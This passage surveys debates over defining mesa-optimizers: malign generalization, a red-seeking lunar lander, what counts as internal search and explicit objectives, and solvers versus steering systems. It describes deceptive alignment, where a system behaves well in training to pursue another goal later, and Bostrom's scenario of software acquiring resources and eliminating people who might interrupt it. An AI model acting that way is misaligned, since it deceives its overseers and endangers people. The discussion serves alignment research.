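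Barnett credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, but a commenter noted that Wijk had taken it from a post by Paul Christiano and used it slightly differently. The online post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* quotes Christiano's account of malign failure, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. Christiano reasoned that gradient descent can make a model behave intelligently only in the kinds of situation that training covers, so a malign failure has to use a part of the model that was active in training, under conditions that now make it behave badly. The key collector fits this account because it navigates the new mazes with the same skills that earned it rewards in training.

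Barnett considered his term more intuitive and "less theory-laden" than the 2019 vocabulary. He argued that when people don't understand a phenomenon well, they should describe what they observe, because a wrong model of its causes will lead them to wrong conclusions. He accepted that mesa-optimizers might be especially prone to malign generalization, but they would then be one case of a wider problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also gave a definition that doesn't rely on the 2019 paper's assumptions about internal structure.

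Shah strongly agreed with the post. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense, but he expected them to have the malign generalization problem. He said that Barnett had written the post right after a conversation with him, so his agreement was not independent evidence.

Dai asked for a realistic scenario in which malign generalization happens without mesa-optimization. At first, Barnett had only a logical argument, that if humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, then a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer. The argument is valid, but anyone who thinks that human planning fits the definition will reject the premise that humans are not mesa-optimizers. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately, and said there was about a 50 percent chance that he would write another post with detailed examples.

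### The red-seeking lunar lander

Barnett's January 2020 post, *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes a switch-case agent, which he named after a programming construct that runs different code in different cases. The agent repeatedly identifies the state of the world and carries out the actions stored for that state. It never ranks possible actions by an objective.

His example uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft from Gym, OpenAI's collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. The agent is rewarded for landing on a pad, which is defined as the ground between two flags. During training, every pad is also red, and the agent can see the color, so it may learn to steer by red ground instead of by the flags. Barnett wrote out a possible set of rules for such an agent.

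| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

When red ground is to the left, the stronger right thruster pushes the craft left. When red ground is directly below, both thrusters ease off and the craft descends. If the pads are later blue and a crater is red, the same rules will guide the craft skillfully into the crater. The mazes with red doors show the same kind of failure, but the 2019 paper did not specify how the agent in them works, whereas the craft's whole program is visible and contains neither a search nor an objective.

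Barnett used the word "mistaken" to describe the lander going to the crater instead of a landing pad, but he warned that the word anthropomorphizes the agent, which had located the red ground correctly. He thought it would be equally accurate to say that the agent's goals conflict with its developers'. Under either description, learning more about the world should not be expected to fix the problem, because better information about where the red ground is would only make the agent reach the crater more reliably. One reader suggested that if both descriptions fit equally well, then "it has different goals" may also ascribe something to the agent that it doesn't have.

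The lander touches down safely in the wrong place, which is arguably better than crashing, so it is not clearly malign by Barnett's own definition. He acknowledged this and suggested another example, a vehicle that drives off into the red crater when it could have stopped and waited for instructions. The key collector's surplus keys are harmless too. The lander and the key collector show that skill can carry over to new situations when the intended objective does not, but neither shows that an agent this simple could cause serious harm.

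Barnett answered that the agent needn't stay simple. The stored actions could be sophisticated subroutines, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris", and some could run powerful searches. An agent like this could be as capable as one that searches. Its outermost layer would still only match situations to subroutines, and could still do so wrongly.

A commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris is a search, which seemed to undermine Barnett's example. The commenter described an agent that cries when in pain, grins and moves forward when it sees an attractive mate, and in every other situation searches for the action that will give it the most grandchildren. The two extra rules hardly make this agent less of an optimizer. Barnett replied that the search in his example is not the source of the failure. The commenter, who had thought Barnett was describing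 agents with no search anywhere, withdrew the objection.

However, an agent with a route-finder appears to meet the 2019 definition, because it searches through routes and scores them by travel time. If so, Barnett's example shows that a system's misbehavior may have nothing to do with the objective of its internal search, rather than that a highly capable system can lack internal search. For example, if the agent requests a route to Paris when its owner needs to be in Lyon, the route-finder will still correctly find the fastest route to Paris.

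Another commenter suggested ants as a borderline case. Each ant follows simple rules, and the colony as a whole searches its surroundings. Sometimes the rules lead ants into a "death spiral", in which they follow one another in a circle. This would be hard to predict from the ants' normal behavior, and it could happen even if no individual ant searches.

Hubinger accepted that simple agents can keep their skills in new situations without pursuing the intended objective. He still thought a system would need optimization for its capabilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Shah thought powerful agents could follow heuristics instead of searching, but reported that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing. The disagreement is about how capable a system can become without search, and the lander example doesn't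 resolve it.

### Mikulik's two claims and Shah's three levels

Mikulik sympathized with Barnett's objection and agreed that mesa-optimization makes assumptions beyond the basic worry. He said the paper he co-wrote could have benefited from a broader view of what causes malign generalization. But he thought that talking only about malign generalization would be too limiting. He suspected that solutions to inner alignment would come from a definite view of how agents work, with clear assumptions, reasons those assumptions apply to real agents, and a way to use the agents' structure to align them.

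He separated two claims that the word "mesa-optimizer" combines. The first, which he called "Optimisers", is that optimization is a good description of agents. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward used to train it, however one describes the agent. He was happy to drop "Optimisers" but wanted to keep "Mesa≠Base", which he considered the main claim of mesa-optimization.

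If humans don't compare options against an explicit objective, they are a counterexample to "Optimisers". Their use of birth control still supports "Mesa≠Base", whether they choose it through a careful search or out of habit.

"Mesa≠Base" is also more informative than "malign generalization" because it identifies a possible cause of the bad results, not only the results themselves. A system that competently pursues a goal arbitrarily far from the reward may produce results that are arbitrarily bad by the standard of the reward. Mikulik thought optimization was "too much theory", and he considered the objection that "Mesa≠Base" also assumes too much, since nobody has a good model of what it is for a system to have a goal. He replied that the claim requires only a difference between a system's goal and the criterion that selected the system, and he found it hard to imagine a theory of goals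 that wouldn't allow for one.

Barnett thought a new definition of "mesa-optimizer" could achieve the same thing. If the term covered any network that people can usefully interpret as having goals, whether or not it searches, the gap between the network's goals and the reward would follow directly. Mikulik agreed that such a definition was easy to give, but he wanted a term for the gap that didn't depend on any view of what goals are. He added that having a goal isn't only a matter of how an observer interprets behavior, because neuroscientists can study the processes behind human goals and people experience their own motivations directly. Barnett accepted this and wanted a model of how goals work inside future systems, but he thought researchers should describe the problem abstractly until they had those systems or a model of them.

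Shah divided the problem into three levels of generality.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most general | The system generalizes malignly in some arbitrary way | A controller whose unrelated errors add up to a disaster |
| Middle | It generalizes malignly, it makes sense to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective | A more capable key collector that works by rules and does harm to get keys |
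| Most specific | It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function | A planner that simulates its options and ranks them by the keys they bring |

(The examples are not Shah's.) A utility function is an objective function that scores outcomes. Each level includes the more specific ones, so the planner also belongs to the two more general levels. Shah's most specific level is slightly narrower than the 2019 definition, which doesn't mention a model of the world. At the middle level, he defined the system's goal by the intentional stance, so that goal corresponds to what the 2019 paper called the behavioral objective.

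Shah worried about the middle level, but thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific one. He wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle level. A method that works only on systems with an explicit utility function might look successful and still fail on a system that pursues the same harmful goal without such a function.

Ideally, people would test their solutions against the most general level too. Shah expected most to fail there, but didn't think this alone was a reason to reject them. A system can go wrong in countless arbitrary ways, and a method that guards against competent pursuit of the wrong goal is useful even if it can't prevent every failure. If people accidentally focused on the wrong level, he preferred it to be too general.

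Mikulik agreed, and said he usually meant the middle level when he wrote "mesa-optimiser", though "strictly that's sinful" because the term requires an optimizer. His essay also uses the term loosely. Such usage by one of the paper's co-authors helps explain why the argument over the definition has been hard to settle.

### Reading off the objective

The choice of definition affects what safety researchers try to build. If a dangerous system must contain an explicit objective, researchers could look for that objective in the network's weights and check that it is acceptable. One commenter saw this as a reason to hope that dangerous models do search, because researchers might then be able to separate a model into parts, either through its architecture or with interpretability tools.

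Barnett warned that this plan becomes much harder if there is no explicit objective to find. An inspector could examine every rule in the red-seeking lander without finding a statement that red ground is good. The lander has only three rules, so the inspector could still work out where it would go. But a large network might contain vast numbers of such rules, and the inspector would have to predict their combined effect in a new situation instead of finding an objective and reading it.

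Shah made the same point about Bob, the prisoner who plots for an hour a day. He thought that searching the network's weights for a mesa-objective would not work for systems like Bob, even though they are still risky. This is debatable, because Bob plans toward a definite goal, and someone who inspected him during that hour might find it. But the inspector would have to know when to look, and most of what Bob does would give no sign of the goal.

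Hubinger doubted that switch-case agents would cause much trouble for this approach. He described the version with subroutines as ordinary optimization in which a switch statement determines the objective. An objective made of separate pieces seemed quite natural to him, and a fixed switch statement is easy to read. Most of the difficult work would still happen in the optimization, where the 2019 framework applies.

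Barnett replied with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is simpler to say that this person follows two instructions than that they maximize the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. An objective that needs enough special cases only repeats the program, much like the trivial objective that a bottle cap maximizes.

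Whether the description is useful depends on the agent. If a network contains five subroutines, each with a clear objective, an inspector would learn a lot from the five objectives and the rule for choosing among them. The inspector would need to read the rule too, because the agent that plans a route to the wrong city has nothing wrong with its routing objective. If the network contains thousands of nested conditions and no search, listing an "objective" for each condition would add nothing to a description of the conditions.

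Hubinger was more concerned about agents whose objective changes in a feedback loop with their own optimization. The agent's search would affect which objective it adopts, and that objective would direct its next search, possibly through many layers of recursion. He thought humans seem to work like this, so AI systems might too. Such an agent would still depend on search for its robust capabilities, but its objective would be very hard to isolate.

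Mikulik thought that the readability of an AI system's objectives would depend on how developers achieve progress. If they organize a system as a large flowchart, with separate parts for observing, modeling and searching, he expected its objectives to be more explicit. If they mainly make models larger and use more computation, he thought the resulting systems would probably represent objectives much as humans do. Large language models, which stack many layers of the same kind, are closer to this second type of system. He tentatively thought that developers should want the more explicit type because it would be easier to interpret and safer, but that the other type would perform better with enough computation.

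## What counts as search, and as an explicit objective

Anyone inspecting a network for a search or an objective has to know what would count as one. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that nobody had a precise definition of "optimizer", and Mikulik worried most about this vagueness.

On AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, because researchers couldn't look inside a model and see whether it was searching, though he guessed that most networks in 2021 were not. Even a researcher who could follow every calculation in a network would still need a rule for deciding which calculations are a search and which numbers are an objective.

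One reader of Demski's essay doubted that a sharp rule exists. In the reader's example, a network that recognizes cats learns to model the world of cats and make plans, but its neurons aren't labeled as model or planner. The same neurons might be described either in terms of goals and search or as rote behavior. The reader thought people should ask when a simple model of an AI's behavior becomes useful for prediction, instead of when the AI passes some threshold.

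### Four borderline cases

People in this debate use "search" in at least three ways. Vendrov reserved it for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, which is close to Demski's "selection". In *Searching for Search*, an online post written at Conjecture, NicholasKees and janus (2022) described search more broadly, as shrinking a large space of candidates to one solution that meets some criterion. Wentworth's account, quoted in an early draft of that post, *Searching for Search (old)*, emphasizes generality: a search takes an objective from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it.

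A solver can minimize the cost function x² − 6x + 11 by algebra. It calculates the slope, 2x − 6, sets it to zero and returns x = 3. It never tries another value, so it doesn't search in Vendrov's sense. But it does narrow infinitely many numbers to one, and it meets Wentworth's condition if it accepts a broad enough range of cost functions. Vendrov used a similar example against Wentworth. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving linear equations, computes the answer directly, and he thought it would be quite strange to call it a search algorithm. The same applies to Demski's guided missile, which calculates its heading with a formula.

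Attention layers are harder to classify. They are the part of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that decides which earlier words to use. The layer gives each earlier word i a score s_i for how well it matches what the current position is looking for, and turns the scores into weights:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If an attention layer gives three earlier words scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the layer outputs a blend of their information in those proportions. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from an AI alignment training program, notes that attention might technically fit the 2019 wording because it scans many inputs and reweighs them, but calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

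Attention and the trained version of TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues called an optimizer, both blend their options instead of choosing one, so blending is a weak reason to say that attention isn't search. A better reason to separate them is that TreeQN's scores predict what would follow from each action, while attention scores only measure how well two things match. However, the definition doesn't require a search to predict consequences.

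The third case is the last step of many game-playing networks, which produce one number for each available move and pick the move with the highest. This step compares candidates, so it satisfies Vendrov's reading more clearly than attention does. But counting it as search would make nearly every such network an optimizer, which is evidently broader than the 2019 definition was meant to be. In the 2019 paper's chess example, a DQN agent is expected to need a learned tree search, even though it already estimates the value of each action and takes the highest. If picking the highest number were enough, the agent would already be searching. Programmers also write this step themselves, so training has not produced it.

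It is also unclear what objective this step would serve. In a DQN agent, the numbers are estimates of future reward, so they at least refer to something beyond the network's choice of move. In other networks, they only determine which move the network makes. Picking the highest number then maximizes only the trivial objective of doing what the system does, which a bottle cap also maximizes.

Vendrov hesitated over the last case, a network that takes five steps of gradient descent before it acts. Suppose its internal objective is to minimize (x − 3)² and each step moves x a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. Starting from 0, x goes to 0.6, 1.08, 1.46, 1.77 and 2.02. The network uses the slope at each point to compute the next one, but it needn't compare the points or even calculate the value of (x − 3)² at any of them.

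How much these steps contribute depends on where they start. Suppose the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and a learned heuristic starts at 2.9, within 0.1 of the target. That guess supplies about 12.3 bits. Five steps reduce the error to about 0.03 and bring the total to 13.9 bits, so the steps supply only 1.6. This illustrates why Vendrov didn't find such a system very search-like.

Hubinger and colleagues would apparently count gradient descent inside a learned model as search, just as they count gradient descent in training. They also cited Universal Planning Networks, which have gradient descent built in, as learned systems that perform optimization. The draft of *Searching for Search* includes both views on whether gradient descent is search. It calls gradient ascent on a hill with a single peak a control process, because it follows only one path. It also quotes Wentworth,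 who considers gradient descent a search method because it works for so many objectives.

| Case | Evaluates several candidates and returns the best | Shrinks a large space to one answer | Takes in many objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic solver | No | Yes | Yes, within one family |
| Attention layer | Scores them, then blends | Partly | Only as something to match |
| Highest output in the final layer | Yes | Yes, if there are many moves | No |
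| Five steps of gradient descent | Visits several, may not compare them | Yes, though perhaps only slightly | Yes |

The reading in the middle column is the broadest. NicholasKees and janus pointed out that an image classifier narrows a huge range of possible images, layer by layer, to a single label. Yet people seem to agree that this isn't the kind of optimization they worry about.

The paper's reasons for choosing search don't support the reading in the first column either. Mikulik preferred selectors because he expected them to keep working on unfamiliar inputs. The algebraic solver does this too, since it can minimize a new cost function provided its method applies. The final-layer choice may not, because the numbers it compares may be meaningless on an unfamiliar input. A definition based on comparing candidates would therefore exclude the solver and admit the final layer, although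 only the solver has the property that made search seem important.

### Readings of "explicitly represented"

The requirement for an explicit objective can also be read in several ways. The objective might have to be stored apart from the rest of the system, like the scoring rule in the maze planner. It might have to be easy to extract, as Barnett suggested. Or it might be enough that the system's weights rank the options, whatever form those weights take. The looser wording in the paper's glossary seems to allow this last reading.

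Philosophers and cognitive scientists discussed the same ambiguity decades earlier. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), David Kirsh argued that ordinary intuitions about explicit and implicit representation are inconsistent, though a critic later denied that he had shown this. Kirsh proposed that information is explicit if a system can access it in a constant amount of processing time. More generally, he measured explicitness by how much computation the system needs to extract the information. For example, "5" and "the fifth root of 3,125" refer to the same number, but the numeral is more explicit because it requires no calculation. The difference is much smaller for someone who has memorized the powers of 5.

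Kirsh's measure counts the work the system itself has to do, so unlike Barnett's reading, it doesn't depend on how good researchers' tools are. A later layer of a network might read a value in one step even if no researcher knows where to look for it.

Researchers can also extract information that a network doesn't use. NicholasKees and janus discussed a study that trained probes, simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal activations, on the chess program AlphaZero. The probes could predict "king safety", but they might have been picking up something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even if a probe detects the right concept, that doesn't show that the network uses it to choose a move. A note labeled "michael" in *Searching for Search (old)* suggests that if a system chooses an action by considering a future state, the activations representing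 that state should be among the causes of the activations representing the action.

Suppose a network traces eight routes through a maze, keeps a running total for each, subtracting one for every step, and outputs the route with the highest total. Thousands of weights jointly perform the subtraction, and the same weights also track the route's position on the map. The network clearly compares candidates, so the only question is whether it explicitly represents the objective of finding a short route.

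This network is an optimizer if the objective only has to rank the options, but not if the objective has to be stored separately, because no part of the network contains only the scoring rule. By Kirsh's measure, the eight totals are explicit, since the last layer can read them immediately. The rule behind them is not explicit, because the network applies it without ever having it available as information. The 2019 definition requires an explicit objective function, and the totals don't show why a route with 86 beats a route with 80.

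TreeQN shows that an objective can be stored in a separate part of a network without being easy for people to read. Its designers put the reward predictor and the value estimator in identifiable places, but each is a learned function, and locating it isn't enough to learn which outcomes it scores highly.

The loosest reading admits too much. Daniel Dennett discussed a chess program that might be described as thinking it should get its queen out early, although no part of the program represents that goal. If the program tends to rank early queen moves highly, that preference is encoded in whatever ranks its options, but it is more likely a by-product of choosing moves that help it win than an objective. One could check by putting the program in positions where an early queen move loses and seeing whether it still favors that move. But this tests behavior, and the explicitness condition was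 supposed to make behavioral tests unnecessary.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a middle position between what Kirsh called the structural and process views, which make opposite assumptions about when information is explicit. Its three conditions keep a structural requirement but treat explicitness as a matter of degree. If that is right, there would be no sharp line between optimizers and other systems, even if everyone agreed on what "search" means.

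### Being an optimizer or containing one

A large network that searches will probably do many other things too. The 2019 paper applies "mesa-optimizer" to the whole network, but one reader objected that a network that predicts people might use an optimizer without being one. One of the paper's authors replied that if the machinery is internal and learned, the network can use it for anything, including its own choices. The reader answered that containing an optimizer was significantly different from being one, and that the original definition had seemed to require being one.

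The paper's wording supports both sides. Its definition of an optimizer doesn't specify what the internal search has to control, so a search anywhere inside the system would qualify. But the paper describes the mesa-objective as the criterion the system uses to "select between different possible outputs", which means the search has to determine what the system does.

For example, suppose a network predicts where a delivery driver will be in ten minutes by searching for the driver's fastest route and outputting a point along it. The network fits the definition because it searches using an explicit objective, travel time. But it minimizes travel time only to predict what the driver will do. Travel time is the driver's objective, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network is misaligned because travel time differs from its training objective.

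Shah and Wentworth discovered in an online exchange that they had been picturing different systems. Shah described two systems that use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial route first. The first is an A* search from start to finish, with a single built-in goal. The second formulates subgoals, passes each one to an A* subroutine, and carries out the solutions. Shah had assumed they were discussing the first, because he didn't think the second was a mesa-optimizer. He asked what the second system's mesa-objective would be.

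Wentworth had been picturing something like the system with a subroutine. He answered that a good search often calls itself on smaller problems, so one has to find the outermost call. A search for a way to reach London by Friday might call a search for a flight, which calls a search for a way to the airport. Only reaching London by Friday would be the system's own objective. This works if the top-level process is a search. If the next problem is instead selected by a set of rules, as in Barnett's switch-case agent, there is no outermost search whose objective could belong to the whole system.

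### Searching over compressed options

*Searching for Search* tries to defend the idea of internal search by studying what search algorithms have in common. Familiar ones generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to refine the space of solutions. The early draft breaks this process into smaller steps using the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to explore possible lines of play. Such a program selects a promising position, adds a new continuation, evaluates the result and updates its record of the earlier positions. These steps give researchers specific things to look for in a network.

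However, in a post, NicholasKees and janus pointed out that people usually don't search like this. Instead, people work with compressed versions of a problem, or look at its constraints before considering any solution. NicholasKees and janus propose treating the reduction of 2ᴺ candidates to one as N bits of optimization and asking where the bits come from.

Compression can supply many of the bits of narrowing. Chess masters remember positions better than novices because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. For example, three white pawns can stand on 48 squares in 17,296 ways, so specifying one arrangement takes about 14 bits. If a master considers only 64 familiar formations, specifying one takes 6 bits, and the other 8 bits of narrowing happen before the master compares anything.

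Constraints can narrow a problem in a similar way. A chess player who sees a threat can ignore every plan that doesn't deal with it. Almost any plan for a long trip includes booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A system that searches this way may compare threats or bottlenecks, and it may represent a complete solution only at the end. NicholasKees and janus suspected that transformers might alternate between using early guesses to identify constraints and using constraints to improve the guesses.

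This account fits human planning much better than a list of scored options does. It also weakens the objection that search takes too much computation, but it makes search harder to rule out. If researchers look for complete candidate routes in a maze-solving network and find none, the network may have been searching over bottlenecks instead. NicholasKees and janus noted that such an experiment tests only whether the network represents candidates in a format the chosen method can detect.

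The account also blurs the distinction between search and heuristics. In the pawn example, the master learned the 64 formations long before the game. Under the 2019 paper's toy model, training supplied those 8 bits, and a search during play could supply only the remaining 6. Better compression leaves less to search. A system that compresses a problem until one option remains is using a heuristic, and the post doesn't specify how much comparison must remain to count as a search.

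NicholasKees and janus described their post as a loose collection of thoughts and confusions, and wrote that they hoped to make others more confused so that those people could help.

### The replaceable objective

Wentworth dropped the requirement that search list and compare options. He called listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences "brute force search", which he considered only one kind of search and a very inefficient one. He argued that people who solve hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on particular solutions.

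Wentworth counts a process as search if someone can give it a different objective and it will find a good answer to that one too. One reader objected that this would include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Vendrov still thought Wentworth had described optimization in general, and switched to Demski's word "selection" to avoid confusion.

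On this account, a search can use heuristics and still be general. For example, a program solving a maze can work out a heuristic by first solving an easier problem, the same maze without walls. The solution is a straight line, and its length is a quick estimate of how far any point is from the exit. The search remains general because this method works for any start and any destination.

By the account's practical test, an objective is explicit if researchers can find where it enters the search, replace it, and see the system pursue the new one just as competently. This place is easy to find in handwritten algorithms, though what it contains varies. NicholasKees and janus pointed out that the target is an evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search and a location in A*. They admitted that nobody knows what form a target would take in a learned search, or how it would connect to the rest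 of the network.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a reason to expect the objective to be separate from the search. A search that breaks its problem into smaller ones needs to accept a new objective for each, so even a network trained toward a single objective may benefit from keeping the two separate. Separation also makes a network less likely to break when training changes one part.

Wentworth wanted to use this for safety. If developers could find where the outermost search takes in its objective, they could insert an objective of their choice and eliminate the inner alignment problem, though they would still have to specify a good objective. As evidence that general search exists, he listed tasks that one person's job had required over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad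 by Christmas. He conceded that most people rely mostly on stored answers rather than general search.

Shah doubted that powerful AI systems would have a replaceable objective. He saw no reason for gradient descent to keep a network's heuristics general if the network only ever pursues one goal, since heuristics made for that goal would be more efficient. Replacing the objective would then not be enough to redirect the system. For example, an A* search that estimates distances to the exit will keep exploring toward the exit even after someone changes the destination to a fountain. By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a learned system could plausibly have the structure Wentworth described, but he still expected systems to be much more specialized, with search playing a minor role.

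Wentworth's test can change the verdict on TreeQN, which compares candidates on a learned score but can't be redirected by replacing a single part. In the earlier example, the network gave moving left a score of 8.1. The predicted rewards along the way were zero, so the whole score came from the estimated value of the state at the end of the branch. If the reward predictor were replaced with one for a different goal but the value estimator were left alone, the network could still move left, because its value estimates would still be based on rewards under the old goal.

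The guided missile is the opposite case, since it makes no comparisons but is easy to retarget. Wentworth's account would exclude it only because steering toward a point is a narrow class of problem, and he didn't specify how broad the class has to be.

A replaceable objective is useful for repairing a system, but a system without one may not be safe. A planner that has fused its objective with its heuristics could pursue a harmful goal just as effectively and be harder to correct. The account also includes general solvers that have no goal until someone supplies one, even if they never act on the world. For these solvers, the inner alignment question is about whatever supplies the goals.

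### A matter of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* drops the sharp boundary around what counts as search. Its main example is a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who relies on heuristics learned from years of play and from exploring lines of moves with more time to think. According to the post, networks are likely to work similarly, using a "messy stack of heuristics" that combines parts of different optimization procedures.

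The argument for this is mainly about architecture and builds on the limit that Millidge also described. A standard transformer uses each layer only once per pass, so to repeat a step it has to learn the step again in another layer. NicholasKees and janus noted that an algorithm that reuses its evaluation function therefore needs a much longer description, which weakens the argument that training would favor search because it is compact. According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a network with n layers that could run only n steps of tree search would probably do better with heuristics.

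The post adds that networks can pack many computations into the same set of numbers, which makes a neat, repetitive algorithm look like a waste of space. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that a layer that can do so many things at once has room for another copy of a search step, especially one that helps on many tasks. The reply, given with a lot of uncertainty, was that using the space for something else would probably be more efficient.

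On this view, mesa-optimization emerges gradually. The post suggests that GPT-2 did a little of it, GPT-3 more and GPT-4 more still, and makes testable predictions about what researchers will find inside these networks. If the change is gradual, researchers can study weak forms before dangerous ones appear, and perhaps measure how the ability grows with model size. The post warns that behavior could still change suddenly.

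The post also replaces the question of whether a model "truly" mesa-optimizes with whether it can make long-term plans that could lead to catastrophe. It places language models that reason step by step at the low end of a spectrum. Models that also plan using a scratchpad or database, as many AI systems now do, are in the middle. A system that simulates large parts of the world and picks the plan with the best simulated result is at the high end, and would fit the 2019 definition on almost any reading.

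The graded view handles the borderline cases easily, since attention and five steps of gradient descent can each count as a small amount of search. It also fits humans better than a strict yes or no. But the post doesn't define how to measure the amount. It could be measured in bits, as in the cook example, where comparing four remembered recipes supplied 2 of the 12 bits. To calculate this for a real network, researchers would have to identify its options and the point at which it starts to compare them, and they couldn't agree on either.

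The post says that a grandmaster with one second to move isn't optimizing at that moment, only approximating what earlier optimization would recommend, and it describes mesa-optimization in standard networks in much the same way. This creates another difficulty, because the table of routes recorded from the maze planner is also a product of earlier optimization, and the 2019 definition excludes it. If stored results count as a low degree of mesa-optimization, the term no longer distinguishes a system that optimizes from one that has only been optimized.

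A stack of heuristics also may not have a single objective to compare with the one used in training, and measuring how much a network searches doesn't provide one. One commenter on the post was only mildly interested in how much mesa-optimization happens in a model, and cared more about what kinds of thinking the model does and "towards what ends".

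## Solvers that qualify but do not steer the world

Critics cite missiles, plants and human habits to argue that the 2019 definition excludes systems that can do harm, but it may also include systems that can't. Suppose training produced a network that finds the square root of 2 by trying values of x and keeping the one that makes (x² − 2)² smallest. It would be a mesa-optimizer, even though its objective concerns only a number.

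### Solving and steering

In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper that defined mesa-optimizers, distinguished a system that solves a computational optimization problem from one that reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction. He called them optimizer_1 and optimizer_2, but "solver" and "steering system" are easier to keep apart.

His main example of a solver is a linear program solver, which finds the amounts that maximize or minimize one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Suppose a bakery earns $3 on a loaf and $5 on a cake. A loaf takes one kilogram of flour and a cake takes two. Each needs an hour in the oven, and the bakery has eight kilograms of flour and five hours of oven time. Baking only loaves earns at most $15, and baking only cakes earns at most $20. The best plan is two loaves and three cakes, which earns $21. A standard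 solver starts at a corner of the range of possible plans, such as baking five loaves and no cakes, and keeps moving to a better neighboring corner until no neighbor earns more.

This program fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer, but it doesn't earn the bakery any money until someone reads the answer and bakes. Skalse imagined connecting such a solver to a reinforcement-learning environment, such as a game. Unless someone connected them in a particularly creative way, there would be no reason to expect the solver's output to push the game in any direction. For example, if the game read the bakery's answer as "press button 2, then button 3", the character would move, but not toward any particular outcome.

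The opposite case is a simple tabular agent, which learns by reinforcement and stores a number for each action in each situation. In a maze with 25 squares and four possible moves, it stores 100 numbers. It adjusts them as rewards come in and takes the move with the highest number, so it eventually learns to head for the exit from any square. According to Skalse, it steers its environment without running any internal optimization algorithm. Someone might count picking the highest of four stored numbers as a search, but a table that stores only the best move for each square would steer equally well without that step.

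| System | Runs an optimization algorithm | Steers its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program solver | Yes | No |
| Tabular agent | No, according to Skalse | Yes |
| Chess program in a game | Yes | Yes, on the board |
| Bottle cap | No | No |

(The last two rows are not Skalse's.) Since each property can occur without the other, it is a mistake to infer that a system will steer the world because it runs a powerful search. Skalse found this inference in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined software that searches for a solution to a user's problem and also plans how to conduct that search. Its plan might begin with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse thought this argument starts with a strong solver and ends with a system that steers the world, without explaining how one becomes the other.

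The bakery program's options are pairs of numbers, and no pair means "buy another computer". A faster machine would let it handle a bakery with thousands of products, but would not add any options of that sort. Bostrom's software could find such a plan only if its options included actions in the world and it could predict their effects.

Skalse suggested calling steering systems "consequentialist" or "goal-directed". He recalled that he and his co-authors knew about the difference while working on the 2019 paper, so the breadth of their definition was not an oversight. Demski replied that he "pretty strongly" thought this was the same as his own distinction between selection and control.

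### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger accepted the distinction and thought that the old discussions of optimization daemons were often confused because people missed it. But he gave two reasons to keep worrying about solvers.

Training can turn a solver into a steering system. A solver generally won't make this change to itself, but gradient descent can. Hubinger thought it very likely that in many cases a network would be a solver early in training and a steering system later. For example, a maze network might first develop a crude route-finder that barely affects its moves. If following the routes earns more reward, gradient descent will strengthen the connection between the route-finder and the moves. This change is less likely in a network that only predicts a fixed set of data, because training doesn't reward it for affecting its surroundings.

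His other reason is that a solver is enough for pseudo-alignment, since "every search procedure has an objective" and that objective may be the wrong one. Suppose developers train a network to find the fastest delivery routes in a town where every road has the same speed limit. The network might learn to search for the shortest route, which in that town is also the fastest. In a city with highways, it would search just as competently but send drivers through slow streets when those are shorter.

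The harm in this example is limited to late deliveries. Hubinger's reply justifies studying solvers, but he thought that deceptive alignment, the most serious danger the 2019 paper discusses, probably requires a system that steers the world. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later. A route-finder that only compares roads cannot do this, because none of the options it searches over is a way of influencing its own training.

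Hubinger had also begun to use "optimizer" for a solver and "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. He again preferred a mechanistic definition, though he thought Skalse's concept was also useful. A chess program that compares its possible moves is an agent in this sense. The network that predicts a delivery driver's position is only an optimizer, because it searches over the driver's actions rather than its own.

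One reader asked whether this made agents a special case of solvers, and doubted that such a definition came close to what people mean by "consequentialist". Agents are a special case under this definition, so a tabular agent that runs no search is not an "agent" in Hubinger's sense, even though it steers. The phrase "its own action" is also ambiguous, because printing "two loaves and three cakes" is in a sense an action, and the bakery solver does choose what to print. The definition separates the bakery solver from the chess program only if the options have to represent things the system can do, as chess moves do.

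### Solvers on real computers

Another reader objected that the distinction holds only in theory. On this view, a real solver is a physical machine that changes the matter around it, so every solver is also a steering system, which people confine to a small part of the world with guardrails. It could get past them through unintended side effects or because its task gradually expands.

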